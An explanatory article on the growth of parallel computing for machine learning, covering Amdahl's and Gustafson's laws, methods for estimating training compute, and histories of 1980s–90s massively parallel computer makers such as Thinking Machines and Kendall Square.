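# The growth of parallel computing for machine learning, compared with earlier parallel machines

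## Parallel computing and how its growth is measured

Parallel computing splits one computation among several processors that work at the same time. A serial computer carries out its instructions one after another, so speeding it up requires either faster steps or fewer of them. Engineers have argued for parallel machines since at least the 1950s. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several companies sold massively parallel computers, which have about a thousand or more processors working on one problem. Governments and scientists expected a great deal of these machines, but most of the makers failed.

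Since about 2010, parallel machines have grown again, this time for machine learning. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, using example data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, called matrices, and it can be divided efficiently among many processors. These are usually GPUs, which were originally designed for computer graphics, or other AI chips that are also good at matrix arithmetic. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose main stage of training used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days.

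Comparing this growth with that of earlier parallel machines requires measures that apply to both periods. Some come from an old argument over whether large numbers of processors could be useful at all.

### How processors divide the work

In a SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) machine, all the processors receive the same instruction and each applies it to its own data. A thousand processors can add a thousand pairs of numbers in one step, and the machine is cheap for its speed because they share one control unit. SIMD is inefficient for irregular work, because some processors sit idle when different data need different operations. Thinking Machines, whose early Connection Machines were SIMD designs, gave up the approach in 1991. Gordon Bell, in *Ultracomputers* (1992), attributed the decision to economics, since such a machine could run only one very large job at a time and was therefore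 an expensive way to serve users with varied needs.

The alternative is MIMD (multiple instruction, multiple data), in which the processors run independently. Programmers usually give every processor a copy of the same program and make the copies wait for one another at the end of each unit of work. According to Bell, this was already the general practice in 1992. An AI cluster today combines the two approaches. Groups of arithmetic units within a chip carry out one instruction together, while the chips run as separate processors.

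Designers also have to choose where to store data. In a shared-memory machine, all processors read and write the same memory. Programmers like this because any processor can take up any piece of work, but the switch between processors and memory limits the machine's size, and a larger switch makes each access slower. In a distributed-memory machine, each processor has its own memory and gets other data only through messages. Such a machine can grow almost without limit, but someone has to decide which processor holds which data and when to send it.

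Processors must exchange messages because the parts of a problem depend on each other. In a simulation of heat flow, the next temperature at each point depends on the neighbouring points, and at the edge of one processor's region, some of those neighbours are stored in another processor's memory. In neural network training, each chip typically processes a different share of the data and computes its own proposed changes to the parameters, which the chips must combine before the next step. Reflection AI's software combined these changes in pieces, so that the chips could communicate and compute at the same time. Replacing a routine that interfered with the communication cut the time per step by 10%.

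Bell calculated how long messages take when each processor holds a cube of grid points, n to a side. Each round requires 7n³ operations and the exchange of 6n² words with neighbours. A processor that does 100 million operations a second, with a link that carries a million words a second, spends equal time on arithmetic and communication when n is about 86. A larger cube reduces the share of time spent on communication, because its volume grows faster than its surface. At n = 160 the cube fills a 32-megabyte memory and cannot be enlarged further. Each round then takes 0.3 seconds of arithmetic and another 0.3 seconds of sending and receiving words, so the processor runs at half speed.

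Modern links are much faster, but they still limit how work can be divided among processors. In Reflection AI's cluster, each GPU could exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its rack of 72, but only about 0.05 terabytes (400 gigabits) a second with GPUs in other racks. So the company arranged the work to keep the heaviest traffic inside the racks.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

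Even if communication took no time, a thousand processors might be far less than a thousand times as fast as one, because some work has to be done in order. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl of IBM observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a dedicated machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Since the housekeeping appeared to be sequential, it alone would limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a serial one.

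Amdahl argued in words; the formula that carries his name is not in the paper. Take a program that needs one unit of time on one processor, and let F be the share of that time spent on work that can run in parallel. On N processors this part takes F/N, while the rest still takes 1 − F. The speedup is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/N)

However large N becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − F). A program that is 99% parallel never runs more than 100 times faster.

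Bell used the law to show how demanding a massively parallel computer is. Efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of processors, and for an efficiency of 50% the serial share, 1 − F, must be 1/(N − 1). With 1,000 processors that means a program that is 99.9% parallel. It runs about 500 times faster, and half the machine's capacity goes to waste on account of a thousandth of the program. The requirement tightens as machines grow:

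| Parallel share of the program | Speedup on 1,000 processors | Speedup on 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 990 |
| 99.99% | 909 | 9,091 |
| 99.999% | 990 | 50,000 |

By the mid-1980s people were talking about machines with a thousand or even a million processors, but no one had shown a large speedup on much smaller ones. According to *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize* (Bell, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), Alan Karp, a scientist at IBM, offered $100 to the first group to run a real problem at least 200 times faster on a general-purpose parallel machine. When a reporter asked why he offered so little, Karp said that somebody might win it. Bell doubted that anyone would, but he added a yearly prize of $1,000 for the best speedup.

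A team at Sandia National Laboratories won both prizes in the first round. *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes how the team ran three full-scale programs on an nCUBE, a distributed-memory machine with 1,024 independent processors, each with half a megabyte of memory. The programs simulated waves, an unstable fluid and the strain in a beam. With the size of the problem fixed, the machine ran 502 to 637 times as fast as a single processor. The serial share of these programs was 0.06% to 0.1%, far below the several percent that sceptics had assumed.

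Most of the remaining loss came from messages between processors. When the team took a program that filled one processor's memory and spread it over all 1,024, each processor had about 50 variables. Updating them took about 6 milliseconds. Exchanging data with neighbours could take another 4, or about 40% of the total time, because each message took 0.35 milliseconds just to start.

The team then let each problem grow with the machine, keeping the amount of work per processor constant, and the speedups rose to between 1,009 and 1,020. Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), drew the general lesson. Outside academic tests, he argued, hardly anyone runs the same problem on ever more processors. People who get a faster machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, so the fixed quantity is the time they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the program grows with the problem,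 and the serial part (loading the program, for instance) stays roughly as it was. If s is the serial share of the running time *on the parallel machine*, then

scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s

With 1,024 processors and s at 1%, this gives 1,014, where Amdahl's law with a serial share of 1% gives 91.

The two speedups differ because the serial shares are different quantities. One percent of the time on the parallel machine is only about ten parts in a million of the time that one processor would need for the same enlarged problem. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives 1,014. Gustafson's result is therefore consistent with Amdahl's formula, but it assumes that the problem grows with the machine. Amdahl's limit still applies to a user who wants the same answer sooner, while a user who wants to solve a larger problem in the same time mostly avoids it.

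The value of the reply then depends on whether the larger problems are worth solving. Those problems were also too big to time on a single processor (the wave simulation alone needed 340 megabytes), so the team calculated the speedups from the time that the 1,024 processors spent on messages and waiting. Enlarging a problem can also make a machine look better than it is. Bell reprinted a colleague's list of twelve ways to mislead people about performance, and the fourth is scaling up the problem to hide a drop in speed. Bell's own example was that the distributed-memory machines of 1992 needed matrices with about 25,000 rows to reach 14 billion operations a second out of a possible 20 billion. Typical supercomputer users had matrices with about 1,000 rows, on which machines with several thousand processors delivered almost no performance.

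Machine learning fits Gustafson's assumption unusually well, because larger models and more data have kept giving better results, and its users enlarge the problem whenever they get a bigger machine. But there is a limit here too, because beyond the critical batch size, processing more data per parameter update saves little training time.

### From chips to training compute

The standard unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations done per second. Peak performance is the maker's stated upper limit on a machine's speed. Real programs often run far below it. The program that won the Gordon Bell Prize in 2016 ran at 7.95 quadrillion FLOP/s on Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that had reached 93 quadrillion on a standard test with linear equations.

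Utilization is the share of peak performance that a program achieves. With it, one can estimate the total work done in training a model, its training compute:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed, the utilization and the time in seconds gives about 7×10^25 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether their models pass a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It accepts any method accurate to within 30%.

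The guidelines also describe a second method, which does not require information about the hardware. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes two operations (one multiplication and one addition) on the forward pass through the network and about four on the backward pass. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written to advise the Commission, recommends that companies report both the hardware-based figure and this one, since a large gap between them would reveal an error or a false declaration.

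Reflection AI published enough about its model, Beam, to estimate the training compute both ways. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For the hardware estimate, the company reports 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s, and an average utilization of 18%. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model, and the rest was lost mainly to failures, restarts and lost progress. Multiplying these figures over the full 21.9 days gives 3.6×10^24 FLOP, or 3.3×10^24 excluding the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else, so the two methods agree closely. At the best rate the Sandia team recorded, the nCUBE would have needed about 800 million years to perform as many operations.

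The utilization and the seconds in the formula have to refer to the same period. In the same report, Reflection AI also gives a utilization of 21% for periods when the training was running steadily. Applying that figure to the whole 21.9 days gives 5.5×10^24 FLOP, which is more than 60% too high. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, and after a typical restart it took about an hour to get back to nearly full speed.

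Utilization varies widely, and outsiders usually have to guess it. *EngGPT2* (2026), on a European language model, reports average utilization of about 21% in the main stage of training, with periods at 31%, then about 8% in a middle stage and less than 10% after that. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. The 40% in the example above is high compared with the two reported averages, and at 20% the same chips and days would yield only 3.5×10^25 FLOP. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that a chip can register as busy while it is mostly waiting for data from memory, so low utilization does not mean the chips are idle.

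The peak must also be chosen carefully, because a chip runs faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, and makers tend to advertise the fastest case. For one recent Nvidia chip, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the maker's figure by two to get the speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s. A program that uses 4-bit numbers can exceed 100% utilization when measured against that 16-bit peak. Some stated peaks are also inaccurate. In the tests in *LLMQ* (2025), one GPU reached three quarters of its advertised speed on a single large matrix multiplication, the easiest case, and another reached 108%.

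Estimates of training compute also depend on what counts as training. The Commission includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data the company discards, but excludes failed experiments and the testing of finished models. It counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits it uses. Different sources may use different rules, so a difference of a few tens of percent between two models means little. Growth over the years is still meaningful because it runs to factors of thousands.

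### Growth factors and doubling times

Most quantities in this field grow by a roughly constant factor each year, and writers express that factor in several ways. If something grows g-fold in a year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

Something that grows 2.5 times a year doubles every nine months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated page by a research organisation that collects data on the field, gives its trends as yearly factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 2.5 times a year is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, while growth of 5 times a year is 0.7 and means doubling every 5.2 months. Older sources often use percentages. Bell expected microprocessors to improve by 60% a year, or 1.6 times, which means doubling about every 18 months. He also described this as quadrupling every three years.

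Small differences in the yearly growth factor compound into large ones. Over ten years, a quantity grows about 9,500-fold at 2.5 times a year and about 59,000-fold at 3 times a year. A yearly factor fitted to two or three years of data can easily be off by 0.5, so extrapolating it far ahead is doubtful even when the fit looks good.

Because the training-compute formula multiplies its terms, their growth factors multiply too. If a company doubles its number of chips in a year, switches to chips that are 1.5 times as fast and trains for 1.2 times as long at the same utilization, its training compute rises 3.6-fold. Strictly speaking, only the increase in the number of chips is growth in parallelism.

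### One training run, one machine, all chips

"AI compute is growing" can refer to at least three different things. The first is the compute of one training run, an amount of work measured in FLOP that depends on both the hardware and how long the run lasts. It is becoming hard to say where one run ends. After the three weeks described above, Reflection AI trained Beam for about four more weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs by having it attempt tasks and learn from the outcomes. Many of those GPUs were generating the attempts rather than updating the model.

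The second measure is the capacity of the largest machine, meaning how fast it can compute. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data center in November 2026 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the 20,000 chips in the example were H100s, that data center could in principle do their 100 days of work in 32 hours. A company doesn't have to use its whole machine on one run, and Amdahl's law and the time chips spend exchanging messages may well prevent it from doing so efficiently.

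The third is the capacity of all the AI chips that makers have sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The unit therefore has all the weaknesses of peak performance, and it doesn't measure how well the chips work together. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The total sold is cumulative, so it can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales, to which Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 a year applies.

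Estimating one of these quantities from another usually gives too high a figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than the largest single data center holds even now. But roughly half of the company's compute in 2025 went to running models for its users, and most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of any model.

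## Company histories of the massively parallel computers, 1983 to 1996

The nCUBE at Sandia came from one of about a dozen companies that tried to sell massively parallel computers between 1983 and 1996. Their histories record fairly well what each company built, what it charged and who paid. They are much weaker evidence about why the companies failed, because there are only a few of them, most of the people telling them already knew the outcome, and poor engineering decisions and poor management often occurred together in the same firm.

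### ILLIAC IV

The forerunner of these machines was ILLIAC IV, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began funding in the mid-1960s. Eric Gilliam describes the project in a history of the agency's work on parallel computing. Daniel Slotnick of the University of Illinois planned a SIMD machine with 256 processors, in four groups of 64, that would do a billion operations a second. Many of the components were also new, and they caused the first problems. Texas Instruments could not make the planned circuit packages, which delayed the project by more than a year and cost it $4 million. Burroughs, which was building the machine, could not get its thin-film magnetic memories to work, which added another year and $2 million. Slotnick replaced them with semiconductor chips, which no large computer had used for its main memory before.

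Burroughs moved the ILLIAC IV to a NASA research center in California in 1972, but engineers did not make it reliable until 1975. It cost $31 million instead of the expected $8 million, had 64 processors rather than 256, and ran at about a twentieth of the planned speed. Even so, it may have been the fastest computer in the world for certain problems, such as calculating the flow of fluids. It remained difficult to program, and around 1981 NASA replaced it with a machine that was easier to use.

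### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to lay the groundwork for intelligent machines and make the country a leader in computer science. The project ran until 1992 and produced experimental parallel machines for logical inference, but no successful line of commercial computers. The announcement made people in the United States fear losing the market for intelligent computers to Japan. DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, a program it planned to spend $600 million on in the first five years, according to *Thinking Machines Corporation*, a class report from MIT. One aim was to build computers that would let tanks and missiles recognize targets and understand spoken orders. DARPA gave priority to symbolic processing, in which programs manipulate symbols that stand for things and ideas and do relatively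 little arithmetic.

Stephen Squires, who ran the program's work on computer designs, blamed the delays of ILLIAC IV on trying too many new things at once. He wanted each project to introduce only one new technology and to develop software alongside the hardware. He also spread his funding over several designs, as Gilliam describes. The research firm BBN expanded its Butterfly, a shared-memory machine that could run fairly conventional programs, from 10 processors to 128, and Squires compared the riskier projects against it. Carnegie Mellon University built Warp, in which data passed down a line of processors that each did a different operation. DARPA also funded two machines at Columbia University whose processors were connected in a tree, but dropped both after the early prototypes.

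Squires hoped for a machine that did 100 million FLOP/s by 1987, a billion by 1989 and a trillion by 1992. Peak performance was ahead of this plan at first, since a machine, announced in 1987, from the start-up whose proposal had most impressed Squires had a peak of 2.5 billion FLOP/s. But in 1993 DARPA was still working towards a trillion, with 1996 as the new date.

### Thinking Machines

Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wanted a computer that worked more like a brain, with tens of thousands of simple processors in place of a single fast one. In May 1983 he founded Thinking Machines with Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the laboratory, and Sheryl Handler, who became chief executive and had earlier helped start a genetic-engineering firm. Investors including William Paley, the founder of the broadcaster CBS, put in $16 million. *The Rise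 and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) reports that the company had no business plan and spent its first year arguing about who the machine was for. The research director, Howard Resnikoff, wanted a flexible design that could handle whatever problems customers had. Hillis and Handler wanted a machine for AI research, and they won. In 1984 DARPA gave them a contract worth about $4.5 million to build it.

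The result was the Connection Machine, or CM-1. It had 65,536 processors, 16 to a chip. Each processor worked on one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 letters of text. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* describes the network of chips as a 12-dimensional hypercube. In an ordinary cube, each corner has three neighbours and is at most three edges from any other corner. A 12-dimensional hypercube has 4,096 corners, one for each chip, and a message crosses at most 12 links. The CM-1 was a SIMD machine, and a separate computer ran the main program and issued the instructions.

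Processors this simple suited the AI research of the time. A program might represent knowledge as a network of concepts, with one concept in each processor and messages travelling along the relations between them. Such a program mostly compares and moves small pieces of data, so wide arithmetic circuits would have sat idle. But the one-bit processors made the machine slow at numerical work, because each needed at least 32 steps to add two 32-bit numbers. The CM-1 also had no floating-point hardware. Its only high-level language was a version of Lisp, the usual language of AI researchers, while scientists used Fortran and would not consider a machine without it.

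The engineers finished a prototype with a quarter of the processors in May 1985, more than a month early, and the full machine by the end of that year. But the CM-1 disappointed even its intended users. Any concept that needed more than 4,096 bits did not fit into a processor, and all data had to pass through the separate computer, which was slow. *Thinking Machines Corporation* reports that Gerard Salton, a specialist in text retrieval at Cornell University, described "horrible" results when he tried to search documents with it. Craig Stanfill, an AI researcher at the company, found that floating-point arithmetic helped a program to reason from stored examples by calculating which were most similar to a new case. The lack of floating-point hardware was therefore a handicap for AI as well as for physics.

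A CM-1 cost about $5 million, which few AI laboratories could afford. Counts of how many were sold differ, but all of them show a tiny market. Taubes counts seven sales and says DARPA arranged and subsidized most of them. Gilliam counts about twelve by 1987 and says DARPA bought half of them for its contractors. *Emerging Technologies Multi/Parallel Processing* (Kulas 1987), an internal report for the computer maker Digital Equipment, found that Thinking Machines had shipped ten machines by October 1987 and had orders for seven more. By then, however, Thinking Machines was also selling the CM-1's successor.

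The successor, the CM-2 of 1987, had both Fortran and floating-point hardware. It kept the one-bit processors and added a floating-point unit for every 32 of them, or 2,048 units in a full machine. Because the one-bit processors handled a number bit by bit and the new units needed all its bits together, a chip converted the data between the two forms. David Waltz, who led the company's AI group, told Taubes that many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point units and ignored the one-bit processors. For much scientific work, a full CM-2 was therefore in effect a machine with 2,048 processors. For a later version, the CM-200, the company rewrote the system software to bypass the one-bit processors, and performance rose by a factor of three to five.

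Most Connection Machine customers had far fewer processors than the full design. The US General Accounting Office's 1993 audit *High Performance Computing* lists the 24 Connection Machines that DARPA had placed with laboratories and contractors. None of the 21 CM-1s and CM-2s among them had more than about 16,000 one-bit processors on delivery, a quarter of the full design. A CM-2 of that size had room for 512 floating-point units.

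The CM-2 nevertheless made the company a success for a while. In 1989 the company reported its first profit, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million, and in 1990 its sales reached about $65 million, more than those of any other maker of parallel supercomputers. According to Gilliam, it sold 125 machines over its whole history, only a tenth of them to commercial customers. American Express bought two, and some managers wanted to start a group for business users, but the company never did. Handler also turned down merger offers and a chance to sell shares to the public. She signed a ten-year lease on the company's building at $6 million a year, or about $37 a square foot, when the software company Lotus was paying $8 across the street.

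By then, rivals were building machines from smaller numbers of commodity microprocessors, which were cheap and could run existing software. Hillis eventually chose this approach too, after what Taubes describes as 18 months of internal argument. DARPA gave the company $12 million towards a scaled-down version of a machine capable of a trillion FLOP/s. The CM-5, announced in October 1991, had standard processors and three separate networks, for data, control signals and fault-finding. The chips the designers had chosen were late, so some machines shipped with older, slower ones, and at first the CM-5 was slower than the CM-2. Laboratories had trouble judging the machines they were offered because DARPA did not require its contractors to publish performance measurements at any fixed time.

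The company had meanwhile lost its protector. In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that DARPA had subsidized the sale of some 24 Connection Machines, in some cases paying the whole price. Taubes puts the subsidies at $55 million, or 20% of the company's revenue up to then. That implies total revenue of $275 million, which is hard to reconcile with sales of $110 million in 1989 and 1990 together and smaller sales before that. The true share may therefore have been higher. GAO's list shows that the navy, NASA and others paid for some of the machines that DARPA placed, so private demand was even smaller than the subsidies alone suggest.

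The government stopped the subsidies, and Thinking Machines had to compete for customers. It lost $17 million in 1992 and began to lay people off. Handler's successor, a manager named Fishman, turned to business customers and looked for a partner, but Sun and IBM did not want to take on Thinking Machines' debts, which included $36 million in rent. In August 1994 the company filed for bankruptcy protection. It later re-emerged as a small software company that sold programs for its former competitors' machines.

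Accounts differ on what went wrong at the company. Taubes blames management and describes its expensive lease. At Lotus's rent, the building would have cost about $1.3 million a year instead of $6 million. The difference accounts for a little over a quarter of the 1992 loss, but cheaper offices would not have sold more computers. Gilliam thinks the company served DARPA well and went wrong by also taking money from private investors, who wanted something else. In *Is Parallel Processing Dead?* (1996), Hank Dietz, a parallel-computing researcher who calls his own opinions biased, points to the hardware. The company twice added floating-point units as an afterthought, first to the CM-1's design and then to the CM-5's, and it advertised peak speeds that users could not reach.

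One company's history cannot show which of these causes mattered most, and the accounts of it are not independent. Taubes dates the CM-2 to April 1986, when the CM-1 was just going on sale. Gilliam repeats that date, but Kulas, writing in 1987, puts the announcement in May 1987. In Taubes's account, Resnikoff argues for a general-purpose machine, but in the MIT class report he is the one who wants to stay with AI after the CM-1's problems had become clear. Both may be true of different years, or the story may have changed as people looked back on a failure.

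### The other makers

Kulas is useful because she wrote while the companies were still hopeful. She worked for a competitor and relied on public information, so some of her numbers are estimates. She counted any machine that could connect 100 or more processors as massively parallel, a lower threshold than the usual thousand. By mid-1987 customers had installed 213 such machines, and the makers' combined revenue from them in 1986 was about $40 million.

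| Maker | Most processors offered | Largest machine installed | Machines installed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | 256 | 128 | 85 | $40,000 to $800,000 |
| nCUBE | 1,024 | 256 | 60 | $100,000 to $2 million |
| Intel (first model) | 128 | 128 | 32 | $150,000 to $520,000 |
| Floating Point Systems | 16,384 | 128 | 14 | $600,000 and up |
| Ametek | 256 | not given | about 12 | $75,000 to $890,000 |
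| Thinking Machines | 65,536 | about 16,000 | 10 | $1 million to $6 million |

Only the ten Connection Machines had a thousand processors or more. Floating Point Systems offered a machine more than a hundred times larger than any it had installed. Massively parallel machines appeared mainly in catalogues, and customers learned about the technology mostly on machines with a few dozen or a few hundred processors.

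**nCUBE** was the most frugal of these companies. Three former Intel engineers started it in 1983 with $1.2 million and no institutional investors. In 1987 it had 20 employees and had made a profit for six quarters in a row. Its designers put a processor with floating-point circuits and the links to neighbouring nodes on a single custom chip, so each node needed few parts. Half of its customers were universities and half were companies, including Shell, Exxon and Amoco, which used such machines to analyse seismic data. The 60 machines it had sold contained about 4,000 processors, an average of about 67 each.

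nCUBE's custom chip later became a problem. According to Dietz, the third generation was late, and the second could no longer compete on price for floating-point work. nCUBE then partnered with the database company Oracle and sold its machines as video and database servers, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. It was still in business in 1996, but it had largely left scientific computing despite being well managed. This weakens the case for blaming Thinking Machines' failure on Handler alone.

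**Intel** had the money and the chips that the start-ups lacked. In 1985 its supercomputer division began selling a machine that connected the company's ordinary microprocessors in a hypercube. It hoped to sell more than 100 in the first year, but more than two years later it had sold 32. DARPA then helped pay to develop a faster series called Touchstone and placed it with government laboratories. NASA paid $1.5 million for one with 128 processors in 1989. Gordon Bell, in *The Outlook for Scalable Parallel Processing* (1994), lists the next model, the Paragon, with up to 1,000 processors and counts Intel's ability to sustain a market among its strengths. The division's last large machine, at Sandia, passed a trillion FLOP/s at the end of 1996, and Intel then stopped building supercomputers.

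The British chip maker **Inmos** had designed the transputer, a processor with its own memory and communication links, so that a computer maker could wire many of them together with few other parts. **Meiko**, of Bristol, showed an array of about 150 transputers in 1985 and one of 311 a year later, priced at $850,000. It demonstrated the larger one by calculating the paths of light rays for computer graphics. Floating Point Systems, an American company, also used transputers, but its customers at first had to program in Occam, the transputer's language. Floating Point Systems sold 14 of the machines, laid off about 850 people across its business and cut the project's funds. The chief scientist, John Gustafson, left for nCUBE and soon afterwards disputed Amdahl's law while at Sandia. The chip maker SGS-Thomson bought Inmos in 1989, and Meiko's engineers moved to a new company, Quadrics, in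 1996.

**MasPar** stayed with SIMD after Thinking Machines had given it up. Its machines had up to 16,384 simple processors and cost between $100,000 and $1 million, far less than a Connection Machine. Lynn Stratton reported in a 1992 trade-press article that MasPar had sold 130 systems since January 1990 and that revenue had risen from $6 million in 1990 to $18.6 million in 1991. Customers used the machines for image processing, fluid dynamics and chemistry. One program on a MasPar cross-tabulated four gigabytes of census data in 55 seconds, which the company said was 30 times faster than the largest mainframe.

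Dietz praises the engineering, price and software of MasPar's machines. He thinks the company failed because their peak speed was too low to excite buyers, and because it turned to databases just when scientists were beginning to like its machines. Early in 1996 MasPar avoided bankruptcy by cancelling its next machine and became a software company called NeoVista. In Dietz's view, then, exaggerated peak speeds hurt Thinking Machines, while unimpressive ones hurt MasPar. Both explanations may be correct, but with so few companies it is easy to find an explanation that fits each one.

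**Kendall Square Research**, near Boston, tried to solve the programming problem in hardware. Its KSR1 had between 8 and 1,088 processors, each with its own memory, but programmers could use it like a shared-memory machine. Data had no fixed location, and the hardware found each piece and moved it to the processor that needed it. The company sold first to universities and research institutes, with the University of Manchester as its first European customer, and planned to move on to business computing. It estimated that the business market would be worth about $30 billion within two or three years, compared with about $200 million for computer science research.

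Kendall Square's founder, Henry Burkhardt, criticised DARPA's favourites, complaining to Taubes that vendors living on government money "have no interest in solving customers' problems". But his own customers often depended on public money too. *In the Matter of Thomas J. MacCormack* (1996), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against one of the company's managers, found that some buyers had received "side letters" releasing them from payment if their expected funding did not arrive. Kendall Square counted these as ordinary sales. One customer owed $650,000 of a $1.15 million price only if it received government funding. Edmund West's *U. of Toronto acquires KSR1 parallel computer* (1993) records that in August 1993 the company announced research grants to the university together with the delivery of a KSR1.

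When the practice came to light, the company reversed about half of the revenue it had reported for 1992 and the first half of 1993. Its shares fell from about $24 in October 1993 to $4.38 in late March 1994. Expected orders did not arrive and investors would not provide more money, so the company stopped making computers and cut its staff from about 180 to 50, according to Tech Monitor, a trade publication. By April 1996 it was in bankruptcy. Burkhardt agreed to pay $1.1 million and to stay out of the management of public companies for ten years, without admitting the SEC's accusations against him (SEC, 1996).

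Fraud hastened Kendall Square's end, but the company would not have needed it if enough customers had been able to pay. Dietz also blames the company's processors, which it designed itself and which did not keep up with commodity microprocessors. By 1994 the established computer companies were selling parallel machines built from commodity microprocessors. Cray Research offered one with up to 2,048 of Digital Equipment's Alpha chips, and IBM connected processors from its own workstations.

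### The High Performance Computing program

The end of the Cold War reduced the military's interest in fast computers, but by then the US government had found a new purpose for them. From 1992, its High Performance Computing and Communications program was to tackle "grand challenges" such as predicting climate change and determining molecular structures. It aimed to increase computing speed on real problems a thousandfold by 1996, to a trillion operations a second. According to GAO, nine agencies took part, and the planned budget for 1993 was about $800 million. DARPA had the largest share, $275 million. Only $207 million of the total was for developing computer systems, and the rest was for software and algorithms, networks, basic research and training.

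GAO's auditors examined DARPA's part of the program between June 1992 and February 1993 and found that the agency had arranged for laboratories to acquire 44 machines from Intel and 24 from Thinking Machines, but no new ones from Kendall Square, nCUBE or MasPar. DARPA had paid for the development of the Intel and Thinking Machines designs, and its contracts let the government buy early copies at a discount. In principle this let researchers test prototypes quickly. But researchers and company representatives told the auditors that two or three copies at important laboratories would have been enough, and many of the later machines were finished commercial products. A laboratory that could get an Intel machine quickly through DARPA had little reason to spend two or three years buying a rival's machine through the normal procedure.

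Sales figures from this period are poor evidence of what users wanted. A navy laboratory might have had a Connection Machine because its scientists had compared the alternatives and preferred it, or because DARPA had offered to arrange the purchase. DARPA's officials told the auditors that they were broadening the program and had already paid for improvements to two Kendall Square machines. The auditors did not consider this comparable to buying new machines.

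The auditors' other main complaint was about software. Massively parallel machines had beaten conventional supercomputers on only a few applications, and for most potential users the gain in speed didn't justify the cost of writing new programs. Programmers often had to arrange the messages between processors themselves. Errors could depend on the processors' exact timing, appearing in one run and disappearing in the next, and no tool existed for tracing such errors. Software companies hesitated to help because a program might work on only a few kinds of machine that could soon be obsolete. DARPA paid for early research on languages and compilers, but its policy was to spend little on turning the results into reliable products. Bell had made a similar point in 1992, arguing that the government would do more good by spending the money for the largest machines on training and software instead.

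In a list of its own successes for Congress, the HPCC Program (1994) reported more than 100 scalable parallel systems in use at over a dozen research centers. The market-research firm INPUT (1995) found that the hardware was on track to reach a trillion FLOP/s by 1998, two years later than originally planned, and that the software was still behind. It suspected that the machines could already do more than their users knew how to do with them. The Clinton administration and the new Congress agreed to continue the program, but there was now a recommendation to stop paying computer manufacturers to develop hardware.

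## Forecasts of massively parallel computing and their outcomes

Unlike the company histories, forecasts are free of hindsight, and those made about massively parallel computers around 1990 often included a year or a price. Danny Hillis of Thinking Machines and Gordon Bell, who had led the design of Digital Equipment's minicomputers, argued publicly about these machines for years. Hillis expected them to take over most large-scale computing. Bell thought the government was buying them too early and that most of their makers would fail.

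### Hillis's case for mass computation

In a 1992 essay, *What Is Massively Parallel Computing, and Why Is It Important?*, Hillis argued for massively parallel computing by comparing computers with factories. A factory can speed up its work by passing each car along an assembly line, or by building engines on one line and frames on another. Computers use both methods, but the number of steps limits the gain, since a ten-step job can never have more than ten things going on at once. A machine that moulds hundreds of plastic forks at once avoids this limit. The equivalent in computing is data parallelism, in which many processors perform the same operation on different data. More data can keep more processors busy, so Hillis saw no obvious limit to the power of such a machine.

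Gustafson also assumed that the problem grows with the machine. Hillis admitted that processors have to exchange data and that the network for this was the most complex and expensive part of the machine. But he thought most of the exchange patterns that came up in practice had turned out to allow parallel processing.

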